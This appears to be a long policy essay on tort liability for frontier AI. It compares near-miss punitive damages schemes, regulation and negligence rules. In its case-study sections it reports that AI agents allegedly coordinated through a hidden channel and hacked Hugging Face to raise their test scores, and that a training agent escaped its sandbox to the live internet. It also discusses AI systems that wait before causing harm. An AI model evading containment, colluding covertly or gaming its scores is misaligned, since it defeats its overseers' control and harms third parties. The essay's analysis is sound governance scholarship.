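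Weil gave Filan several reasons to expect failures anyway. A system might have goals that extend only to its current task, so the prospect of being caught would not deter it. Another might have ambitious goals but lack the ability to achieve them, and be shut down after defrauding people online to gather resources. Even a patient system might act early despite a real chance of failure, because its developers could retrain it and change its goals while it waited. Weil took this last point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

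These are good reasons to expect some near misses, but the systems most likely to have them may not be the most dangerous ones. Suppose one model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that ends in a judgment. A second model is more capable and better at waiting until it can succeed, so its chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and its chance of such a near miss is 1 per cent. For expected liability to equal the expected harm, the award would have to be $20 billion for the first model and $2 trillion for the second. A company that can pay only $10 billion would expect to lose $1 billion by releasing the first model and $100 million by releasing the second, although the second is ten times as likely to cause the catastrophe.

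Weil answers that even if a particular system would have no near misses, a very similar one probably would, and the developer must guard against both. This helps if the developer cannot tell which kind it has built. But a developer that thought the two imaginary models equally likely would still expect to pay only $550 million, while the expected harm would be $11 billion.

He told Filan that no one knows what form the risk will take. Some kinds of failure may not be preceded by smaller accidents, and for those, he said, "you're going to want other policy tools". This is a large concession, because many supporters of a pause most fear an AI system that waits before causing harm.

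### Accidents without a victim

A near miss in the everyday sense often hurts nobody. When readers discussed Hanson's plan online, one objected that liability covers harms, not risks, so a near miss would give nobody a claim. The reader acknowledged that legislators had sometimes imposed fines for creating a danger, as with pollution, but considered this regulation rather than liability. The reader thought it would be simpler for the government to prohibit the risky behaviour.

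Another reader replied that Hanson meant accidents that cause real harm short of extinction. For example, an owner who lets an AI system send emails unsupervised makes ordinary fraud easier, and the victims could sue. The same carelessness might also make an engineered pandemic easier. The objector accepted this and became more sympathetic to the plan after understanding that it adds to the damages for AI accidents and does not create a new right to sue over risks.

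When a reader asked Hanson to define a near miss, he said it was any event in which one party hurts another that it had a duty not to hurt, an AI system is involved in causing the hurt, and at least one of his eight conditions is present. This definition keeps the plan within ordinary tort law, but it means a developer owes nothing unless someone is hurt. Under the illustrative values used earlier, with six conditions met, a developer owes about $736 million for an accident that costs its victims $10,000. If the same system fails in the same way and nobody loses anything, the developer owes nothing. The developer would also owe nothing if an AI system copied itself to outside servers and engineers deleted it before it touched anyone's data.

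The near-miss argument depends on accidents that cause harm but leave the developer able to pay the damages. One of Hanson's readers expected most attempts at world-ending harm either to fail before anyone was hurt or to kill so many people that the damages would bankrupt the developer. Frauds, thefts and botched clinical trials would fall between those extremes, but a failed biological attack might not.

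### Winning the case

A victim who has suffered a recognised harm must still connect it to a developer and win in court. Weil expects the connection to be fairly easy to show in most cases, because a particular system does the damage. California's AB 316 also bars a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. But Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that the law has yet to settle who is liable for what autonomous AI does.

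Proving fault may be harder than finding the defendant. In a negligence case, the victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and would have prevented the injury. Weil pointed out to Filan that this is difficult when nobody knows how to build a safe system. A victim might succeed if the company had skipped a precaution that its rivals routinely took, but a court is unlikely to accept that the company should not have built the system at all. Products liability has a similar problem, because a victim who claims the design was defective must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed.

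Strict liability would remove this obstacle and so raise *q*. Weil thinks courts could adopt it for advanced AI without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted.

Judgments also count towards *q* only if they arrive before the catastrophe. If a case takes four years and the developer releases a much more dangerous model every year, the payment for the first model's near miss may come too late to affect the next three, unless the developer already expects to lose.

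### Precautions that prevent one and not the other

Even an award that was certain and fully paid could encourage the wrong work. Suppose the expected harm from a catastrophe (*pL*) is $2 billion and the chance of a near miss (*q*) is 10 per cent, so lawmakers correctly set the award at $20 billion. A developer could spend $300 million on research that halves the risk of catastrophe but reduces the chance of a near miss only to 9 per cent. The research would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, but the developer would not pay for it because it would save only $200 million in expected awards.

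The developer could instead spend $50 million teaching the model to avoid the mistakes that lead to lawsuits. If this cut *q* to 0.01 but left *p*, the risk of catastrophe, unchanged, the developer would save $1.8 billion. A fixed award gives the right incentive only if a precaution reduces both probabilities by the same percentage.

Weil told Filan that developers might "iron out" all the accidents that lead to lawsuits without solving the catastrophic risk, which he called "a failure mode I'm worried about". His formula should prevent this, because the jury recalculates the award in each case. After the $50 million cosmetic fix, the correct award for any remaining near miss would rise to $200 billion, and the developer would gain nothing from the fix. In practice, no developer could pay that much. For a developer with $10 billion, the fix would cut the expected payment from $1 billion to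 $100 million, so it would still save the developer money.

The other safeguard in the formula is elasticity, Weil's measure of how much the precautions against an injury also reduce catastrophic risk. But the formula compares each injury's elasticity with the average for all the injuries the system causes, so it divides the charge for catastrophic risk among the victims without reducing the total. If dosing errors were the only harm in the clinical trial, their elasticity of 0.2 would also be the average, and their victims would collect the entire charge. Weil says he wants punitive damages only for accidents whose prevention would tend to reduce the larger risk, so a judge might refuse to award them here, but the formula itself has no such cut-off.

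A developer in that position could still reduce the damages it owed by reducing the catastrophic risk directly, provided the jury noticed. So Weil's plan can work even if the accident and the catastrophe have little in common, but only if experts can measure the risk of catastrophe well. Hanson's plan depends much less on experts and more on the accident resembling the catastrophe.

### What developers expect

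Liability for near misses has one advantage over relying on developers' fear of extinction, because it could influence even someone who thinks extinction is impossible. An executive who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover may still worry about a $20 billion judgment.

But the same executive probably also expects few near misses. When a reader raised a similar point, Hanson answered that if near misses are rare, lawsuits will be too, and the effect on the industry will be modest. That is reassuring if the executive is right, but if not, the developer underestimates both *p* and *q* and takes too little care. Filan suspected that such misjudgment might be a bigger problem than selfishness, given that many people put the chance of disaster from AI development above 10 per cent. Weil relies on his insurance requirement to correct such misjudgment.

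Developers also currently have little reason to expect awards anywhere near *pL*/*q*. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts have not adopted the idea. When Filan said this made him nervous about Weil's plan, Weil replied, "You should be." Weil thinks litigants should put the argument to judges but would not count on success.

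### The chatbot suits

Bereaved parents brought the best-known early lawsuits against AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, helped file the first suits against Character.AI.

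These cases meet several of the conditions for deterrence. A child has died, the parents can sue, and the conversations took place on the defendant's own service, so it is clear which company's model was involved. The parents must still prove that the chatbot caused the death. Officials have also sued over chatbots. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants to limit what OpenAI does with children's data and to stop it from presenting ChatGPT as safe.

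An award to the parents would reveal much less about catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid another such case would check users' ages, direct people in distress to human help and end conversations about suicide. These measures would not stop a model from stealing passwords or helping someone make a pathogen. The two risks are somewhat connected, because a chatbot that encourages a desperate teenager is doing something its developer presumably did not want. Internal documents might also show a jury that the company rushed its safety testing in general, which could reveal more about the larger risk than the death itself does.

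Neither damages scheme handles a lawsuit over a suicide well. Under Hanson's formula, with a loss of $10 million, *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, a jury that found a wide scope of tasks and negligent monitoring would award $99 million, even if it thought the case had nothing to do with foom. Under Weil's formula, the family's share would depend on what other injuries the model had caused. If the model had caused only suicides, the families would receive the whole charge for extinction risk.

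### OpenAI's containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would raise their test scores. LASST also says OpenAI ran the test without the filters meant to block high-risk hacking. The agents allegedly stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems, as reported in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

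This is close to what Hanson and Weil had in mind. There was a victim, California has a law against hacking, and both companies announced the incident themselves. Better containment would also plausibly help against a system with worse aims. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million (an invented figure), Hanson's formula with the same *M* and *F* would give $162 million for three conditions, such as agency, theft and negligent monitoring. Adding wide scope and deception would raise that to about $1.5 billion.

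Under Weil's method, OpenAI's expert could argue that the agents were only pursuing a better score and so risked nothing like a catastrophe, while the other side's expert could point to hundreds of agents coordinating in secret. Weil told Filan that a developer might owe little extra if it could show that, before the accident, it had been confident its system had only narrow goals. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI failed to discover the agents' break-in for days. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had such confidence.

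A jury may never hear that argument, because Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit. LASST sued on 29 September, arguing that it had standing because the hack had forced it to divert staff and money. It asked for a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Constantin reports that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits sued five AI developers in November, also seeking an order rather than compensation. Both suits seek something closer to pre-harm enforcement than to the liability that Hanson and Weil propose.

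A second failure that autumn had no obvious plaintiff. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was fixed and had tested the system for other weaknesses.

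The chatbot's operator might complain of unauthorised use, but a court would struggle to find a loss worth compensating. The event was not a near miss by Hanson's definition, and Weil's formula multiplies by the plaintiff's compensatory damages, so OpenAI would owe nothing or almost nothing under either scheme. Yet the event revealed more about catastrophic risk than a suicide case would. In its *safety case*, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS quotes the company's admission that the incident "exposed a gap" in its network controls. An expert estimating the chance of a much worse escape would want this kind of evidence, but without a victim there is no trial at which to present it.

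OpenAI changed its behaviour without waiting for a court judgment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. By late October it had decided to keep frontier models off the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists among the company's safeguards during research sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment.

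Weil could say that the expectation of liability was already influencing OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that, two weeks before the August announcement, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave other reasons. It cited the hack itself and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. A company that already fears what its models can do may not need a damages award to slow down, so the episode is little guide to how a less worried company would respond.

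Hanson's expectation that small failures are common has some support. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The non-profits' complaint lists others, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government health database. Few of these incidents could have ended in catastrophe, and they came from systems that were bad at staying hidden or did not try to. Incidents also don't count towards *q* until they produce judgments. LASST's suit appeared to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems, and it did not ask for any money.

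## Liability as the main instrument or as a supplement to regulation

In a May 2024 Lawfare article, van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing frontier AI. Two of them belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford-based non-profit, and one, Ramakrishnan, teaches law at Yale. Weil replied that August, arguing that liability should be central and other instruments should fill the gaps it leaves.

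In one of the article's examples, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts without being asked to. Both sides would let the victims sue the developer, and both think that existing tort law does too little to prevent a catastrophe. They disagree about whether liability or regulation should be the main way to prevent one.

### What lawsuits add to a regulator's rules

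Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law has an advantage over regulation in a field that changes quickly, because a court judges one company's conduct after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to keep its rules up to date beforehand. They also think courts are harder for an industry to capture, because a company that wants lenient treatment has to win over judges across many states instead of one agency. This protection is only partial, since industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit tort claims.

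Liability can also make companies more likely to obey the rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator requires a test that costs $30 million, fines companies $50 million for skipping it, and catches one violation in five. The expected fine is only $10 million, so a company saves money by skipping the test. But courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. If skipping the test also adds $25 million to the damages the company expects to pay, the expected cost of skipping rises to $35 million, more than the cost of the test.

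Unless the legislature has said otherwise, a court can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that its competitors take, even if the company followed all the regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of conditional liability shields partly because a shield would remove this reason to do more than the regulations require.

Weil does not dispute any of this, but most of it explains why liability is useful alongside regulation. His case for making liability the main instrument depends on how he answers their list of liability's weaknesses.

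### Causation, diffuse harm and slow courts

A victim has to show that something the developer did led to the injury, often through the actions of other companies and a user. Weil's comparison with carbon emissions is a good reason to prefer liability to a tax on AI risk, but a victim who never learns that AI was involved won't sue the developer. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests making claims over AI harm easier to prove, as one part of a policy mix, but that would help only people who know whom to sue.

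Weil concedes that some harms give nobody grounds to sue. If AI-generated propaganda swings an election, for example, no voter has suffered a physical injury or lost property.

Weil's answer to very large harms is the punitive damages for near misses described above. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the further difficulty that judges sometimes limit a company's liability when it looks "enormous" or "indeterminate", even when the harm has happened. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to approve a $2 billion award for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

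Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle, so courts get few chances to develop the law. This is one reason Weil wants a statute, and he says his argument for liability is not an argument for judge-made law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that the prospect of a long, expensive case can itself make a company careful.

A statute would meet the objection, but one attraction of tort law is that it already exists, and Weil's plan loses that advantage because it needs legislation, as licensing does. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) thinks it would be a mistake to count on Congress, given its record on technology. He looks to the states as well, and helped to design a liability bill in Rhode Island. But a state legislature that can pass a liability statute can also pass a safety rule, so the choice between them has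 to depend on which would work better.

### Who has to estimate the risk

Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries know enough to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts can hear experts, but many of the leading ones have close professional and social ties to the companies. Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk needs an estimate of the risk's size to determine which precautions are worth taking. Regulators also have to make that estimate before release, without the evidence a jury would have after an accident.

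He is right that regulators can't avoid the problem, but they may need a less precise answer than a jury does. Suppose a model is worth $400 million to the world and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Experts put the probability between 0.1 and 5 per cent, so the expected harm is between $1 billion and $50 billion. An official can refuse a licence without deciding which experts are right, because even the lowest estimate of expected harm exceeds the model's value. A jury setting punitive damages has to choose a number. The official loses this advantage if some experts put the probability at 0.01 per cent, since the expected harm would then be only $100 million and the model might be worth releasing.

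Officials can also improve their information by ordering tests. And if they discover before release that they were wrong, nobody has yet been hurt.

Ordinary strict liability, without the punitive damages, requires less of the government than either. A court measures the harm that occurred and does not have to estimate a probability. Weil relies on this in *The Case for AI Liability*, where he argues that safety rules impose costs immediately and therefore need broad agreement about the danger, while liability does not. Developers pay little if AI turns out to be harmless and a lot if it turns out to be dangerous. This argument is strong when legislators disagree with one another, but weaker when developers disagree with everyone else, because liability influences developers through what they themselves expect to pay.

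### The winner's curse

In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated the value most, so the winner often pays too much. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect something like it under liability, with the companies that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally", being the most eager to develop and release them.

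Suppose several developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release. Each would have to pay in full for any harm, but there is still a one in ten chance that it underestimates the danger and releases its model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases its model is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten. Higher damages would make developers more cautious, except those convinced that their models are harmless.

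A licensing authority would judge all these models from a single point of view. If it knew less than the developers and had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving models of this kind, it would still do better than liability with ten developers, though slightly worse with three. Using both would be safer than using either alone, because a dangerous release would require a mistake by the authority as well as by a developer. With ten developers, the chance of such a release would be about 20 per cent if the two kinds of mistake were unrelated.

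The comparison is rough, and some of what it leaves out favours Weil. When the authority makes a mistake, all ten developers may release their models at once. Developers also read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their mistakes probably coincide more often than the figures assume, which would lower the 65 per cent. But the number of companies able to build dangerous models matters a great deal, and that number grows as the technology gets cheaper.

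Weil accepts that irrational developers are an important concern and relies on his insurance requirement to restrain them. This helps, but a developer can get quotes from several insurers, and the cheapest will come from the insurer that thinks the model is safest. Car insurers learn from thousands of claims when they have been too optimistic, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Early signs suggest that insurers are being cautious, however. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

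The 2026 version of their economic model gives the worry about optimistic developers a formal basis. They assume that a developer must pay for all the harm its algorithm does to other people. If it estimates that harm as society does, its own interest coincides with society's and it makes the right decisions. If it is more optimistic, it behaves as though the value of a release were

*social value* + (*harm society expects* − *harm the developer expects*).

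If a model has benefits of $400 million and an expected harm of $1 billion, releasing it costs society a net $600 million. But a developer that expects only $300 million of harm will expect a net gain of $100 million, and one that expects no harm will always release the model.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a single developer, so their result supports the premise of the winner's curse but doesn't show how competition makes it worse. They also measure welfare by society's estimate of the danger and assume that developers are the ones who are too optimistic, so their model doesn't count the damage a regulator would do by exaggerating the risk. They acknowledge that liability performs well if developers know much more than regulators, the two don't disagree much, and courts can enforce the damages. Weil thinks developers do know more. Evidence that many of them also underestimate the risk would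 have to come from outside the model.

### Liability combined with mandatory testing

In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to the middle of the positions argued in the Lawfare exchange. In their model, the developer first chooses how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are less certain. The developer can try it on a small group to learn how much harm it does before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

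Official approval alone is not enough because the developer still bears little of the harm from approved algorithms, so the developer aims for too much novelty. Unlimited liability corrects all of the developer's decisions, but limited liability, which caps damages at the developer's revenue, leaves the developer too willing to skip the trial.

| Who decides on testing | No liability | Damages limited to revenue | Unlimited damages |
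|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Wrong novelty, testing and release decisions | Wrong novelty and testing, right final release decision | All decisions right |
| The regulator, which always requires it | Too much novelty, and harmful releases | All decisions right, if testing is worthwhile | All decisions right |

Limited liability works once testing is compulsory because the developer knows the harm before it releases anything widely. If the harm exceeds the revenue, damages will take all the revenue, so the developer has nothing to gain by going ahead, even if it could never pay the rest. The developer also doesn't need anyone's permission, which the economists regard as an advantage.

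The 2023 model supports combining liability with a rule that applies before harm occurs, but it assumes that a small trial reveals the harm perfectly. That is reasonable for an algorithm that regularly gives users bad medical advice. However, a trial would probably reveal nothing about an AI system with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or about one that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to cause harm. The developer would then release a system that might do far more harm than the developer could pay for, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

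The later version does not simply overturn this result, because its main model starts with an algorithm that already exists. Approval therefore no longer has to deter developers from building something too risky, which it failed to do in the 2023 version. Neither main model covers a developer that both chooses how dangerous a system to build and underestimates the danger.

### Innovation and new safety research

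Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that strict liability can block AI systems that do more good than harm. In response, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting developers escape the cost of their risks is a poor substitute because it helps dangerous projects as much as useful ones.

The principle is sound. In the opening example, a $200 million subsidy would make the model's release profitable by closing the gap between the $600 million it was worth to the world and the $400 million it earned. But officials would have to know that the uncollected benefit was about $200 million and not $50 million. Weil's remedy for the side effects of liability therefore relies on officials to estimate benefits, even though he prefers liability because they are badly placed to estimate risks.

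He also argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, because some rules will be too strict and others too lax.

His most persuasive argument concerns safety methods not yet invented. A regulator can require a company to adopt an established practice but can't easily require it to discover a new one. Suppose a developer already takes reasonable care and its model still carries $200 million of expected harm, which $60 million of research would halve. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing either way, so it doesn't fund the research. Under strict liability, the research saves it $100 million in expected damages, so it goes ahead.

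Weil overstates what van der Merwe and colleagues wrote when he says they acknowledge that only strict liability has this effect. They call strict liability's incentive "especially clear" and add that negligence can also push companies beyond the regulations when courts look to industry standards. But Weil's point about new research still holds, because an industry standard is by definition something that companies already do.

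Strict liability has two limits as an incentive for safety research. First, much of the benefit of that research goes to competitors, and Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that liability alone is not an effective tool for such public-good problems. Second, Chen and Hua found that liability could not produce a fully efficient result for research aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. Strict liability therefore most strongly encourages research that also prevents ordinary, frequent harms.

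### The gaps Weil would fill with other policies

Weil lists several problems that liability won't solve, besides the possible absence of near misses. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or foreign companies might ignore American judgments. A treaty between countries to enforce each other's tort judgments would help, particularly if it included the United States and China, but he doubts it is feasible. Liability would also lose much of its force if governments nationalised AI companies, though he points out that most forms of regulation would too.

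Liability also may not be enough to prevent model theft. A company may be liable for what criminals do with a stolen model but still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Weil thinks specific security rules may be justified here, along with direct government help.

Weil uses the example of *open release*, where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. If terrorists used a modified version of Meta's Llama 4 to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese companies learned from Llama 4 and caught up with their American competitors, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a system that hurt people, no court would hold Meta liable for that harm. Weil therefore allows that some direct regulation of open release may be warranted, and that governments may need to coordinate internationally or relax antitrust law to slow a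 race between developers.

These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. Weil would accept rules for security and perhaps for open release, and van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort suits. Each side still has a point that the other hasn't answered. Van der Merwe and colleagues can say that a confident developer, backed by a confident insurer, could release a disastrous model under Weil's plan without any official having the power to stop it. Weil can say that regulators don't know which precautions would make a very capable system safe, so their rules might burden everyone and still miss the danger. (He also took his opponents to be recommending the American law on nuclear accidents as a model, but they had cited it only as an example of a legislature changing liability by statute.)

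### Wentworth's case for lawsuits

John Wentworth works on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), he puts liability first among the projects he would take up. He wants lawsuits to change how companies make decisions, but doesn't expect any realistic law to make them buy "extinction insurance".

Wentworth predicts that if a safety test found something alarming in a new model, a major developer would hold some meetings, retrain the model until it passed without fixing the underlying fault, and release it under pressure from senior executives. A company that had to pay damages for several such releases would eventually build a process that could stop one, and that process would be in place when a much more dangerous model came along.

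He would start in the courts, with an organisation that looked for injured people and gave them lawyers. Early cases might concern the false statements that chatbots invent, fake videos of celebrities, or employees who use a model to write fraudulent reports. He would also comment on proposed federal rules and consider more ambitious legislation, so he doesn't offer liability as a replacement for everything else.

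Wentworth's model is workers' compensation, under which American employers began to pay a fixed sum for each injury at work, regardless of fault. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, he describes how this led companies to fit safety devices and enforce safety rules, and how accident rates fell while companies kept hiring. He emphasises that liability, unlike a ban, lets a business carry on if its benefits exceed the harm, because it can pay the damages.

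For the same reason, Wentworth rejects punitive damages. He thinks an award set higher than the harm to force a company to change works like a ban. His one possible exception is for harms where few of the victims sue. This puts him at odds with Weil, though perhaps less than it seems, because Weil sets his awards at the expected cost of a catastrophe, and a company with a valuable enough model could still pay and continue. But Wentworth's rule as stated would forbid those awards, and without them his scheme would not charge developers for the risk of extinction.

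His case therefore depends on whether the habits companies learn from small lawsuits would also protect against large dangers. One reader of the governance post worried that companies would focus on winning lawsuits rather than on what was actually safe. Wentworth replied that it would be much easier to adjust a liability system that companies already took seriously than to get them to take safety seriously in the first place. The first reader expected the companies to lobby against any such adjustment. Another reader argued that precedents about deliberately malicious tools would do little about autonomous agents that hack into computers by themselves, which people in the safety community fear most.

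The comparison with factories is also weaker for catastrophes. Injuries at work were common, so employers learnt quickly what caused them and what prevention was worth. Developers would learn just as quickly about invented facts and fake videos, but they would get very few lessons about catastrophes. A safety team with the power to stop a release over invented facts or fake videos might well use it over a catastrophic risk too. It might also have learnt to look only for the problems that had cost the company money.

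### Whether developers should pay when they were careful

Wentworth and Weil want strict liability, and Wentworth would extend it to deliberate misuse. He reasons that any widely sold product will sometimes reach people who will misuse it, and that only the manufacturer can redesign it. One reader answered that a better design can prevent the same mistake for every user, but a malicious user will look for a way around it. The reader added that such a user can do enough damage to bankrupt a company whose product is good for the world overall. Wentworth then suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victims and recover what it could from the culprit, and he would apply this to gun makers too. The reader still thought that a potential victim could often prevent the harm more cheaply than the manufacturer could.

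Others in the safety community think advocates should not ask for strict liability. They consider it unfair to hold a company liable when it did everything it reasonably could, particularly when nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. Courts have set standards of care for other technical products with help from experts. These critics find the comparison with blasting weak, because everyone agrees that explosives are dangerous, while experts still disagree about whether AI is. They also doubt that legislators would vote for strict liability. They would keep a fault-based system but require the developer to prove it had been careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise favours negligence over strict liability, but also considers regulation before harm occurs urgently necessary.

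Reversing the burden of proof would help victims who can't see inside a developer's operations. It wouldn't address the harm that remains when a developer has taken every known precaution, or the question of whether the developer should have built the system at all. Weil argues for strict liability because of those two problems, and both get worse as systems become so capable that no one knows how to control them.

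Fault-based rules also cost more to use. If an AI agent destroys $20,000 worth of someone's business records, a dispute over whether the developer took reasonable care could cost more in expert fees than the victim lost, regardless of which side has the burden of proof. One defender of strict liability argued that, for claims of that size, the realistic alternative to strict liability is no liability.

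## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for dangers

When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, it creates a record of what it found. The record may help the developer fix the model, but it may also help victims win their case if the model later hurts someone. This conflict is central to Ramakrishnan's 2026 argument against relying on liability. In a summary for The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, he called tort liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse".

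### Safety records as evidence

Records of a model's dangers can help victims show that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk. Evidence that the company knew exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company therefore has a reason not to run tests that might reveal dangers and, if an early result alarms it, not to investigate further or tell anyone. Bad publicity would discourage companies from looking for dangers even if nobody could sue, but Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits make the problem worse. Legal scholars have long said the same about makers of toxic chemicals.

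Test records can also protect a company, and a company deciding whether to run a test cannot know whether the results will help or hurt it in court. Both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on OpenAI's testing. The parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that the model passed thorough tests, including some on users' mental health.

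Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods are also tempted not to look for dangers, but government agencies can order them to test their products or report dangers. AI developers face much less of this pressure, and few outsiders could find the dangers in their place. Ramakrishnan notes that even the leading independent testers have close ties to the developers and need their permission to examine the models. Society therefore depends heavily on the companies to discover whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

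### The effect under negligence and strict liability

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $10 million investigation would let the developer halve that chance, but would leave a record of any dangers the developer could not remove. The investigation is worthwhile because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

Victims have a 40 per cent chance of proving that the model caused their injuries without the record, and a 90 per cent chance with it. Under negligence they must also prove fault, which a jury would find in 75 per cent of cases if the company had not investigated. If it had investigated, that figure might fall to 20 per cent because the jury credited its diligence, or rise to 90 per cent because the company had released a model it knew to be dangerous. The table gives the developer's expected costs in millions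 of dollars, including the cost of the investigation.

| Rule and evidence | Without the investigation | With the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims can always prove causation | 100 | 60 |
| Strict liability, proof of causation depends on the record | 40 | 55 |
| Negligence, the jury gives credit for investigating | 30 | 19 |
| Negligence, the jury treats the record as proof of fault | 30 | 51 |

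The top row matches the standard economic result. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. He and Louis Kaplow found the same in another paper that year. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), summarizing both papers in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, write that the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

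Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is closer to the second row. Suppose a developer can either run a model on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download. A criminal's use of the model on those servers can be traced in the logs, but if the criminal downloads a copy, the victims will often be unable to prove which model was involved. Open release is more dangerous in this example, but it leaves less evidence. Negligence gives the developer a reason to hesitate anyway, because a jury might find the open release itself careless, and strict liability removes that reason.

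Evidence of bad conduct can still matter under strict liability. A company that knowingly took a serious risk could owe punitive damages, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a defendant behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a mistake because compensation alone can deter too little.

Negligence also helps judges deal with missing evidence, because they often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Judges might also relax the proof against a developer that carelessly failed to keep logs. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, judges might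 instead dismiss more cases for lack of proof that the model caused the harm.

### Gambling to stay solvent

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence where the harm could bankrupt the developer, for the reason Shavell gave: a company can escape liability by taking proper care. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion of assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes:

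- a basic one that costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe;
- an advanced one that costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 per cent chance;
- a comprehensive one that costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 per cent chance.

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability the company would choose the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million, because it can lose only its $5 billion. Under negligence it would pay for the advanced programme if that satisfied the jury. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too weak. If juries insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would choose the basic one rather than spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million.

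His newer argument is about a company that has already caused a ruinous harm and is waiting for the judgment. Such a company may take large risks to try to earn enough to survive, which economists call *gambling for resurrection*. If the gamble fails, the shareholders lose nothing more, because they were going to lose everything anyway.

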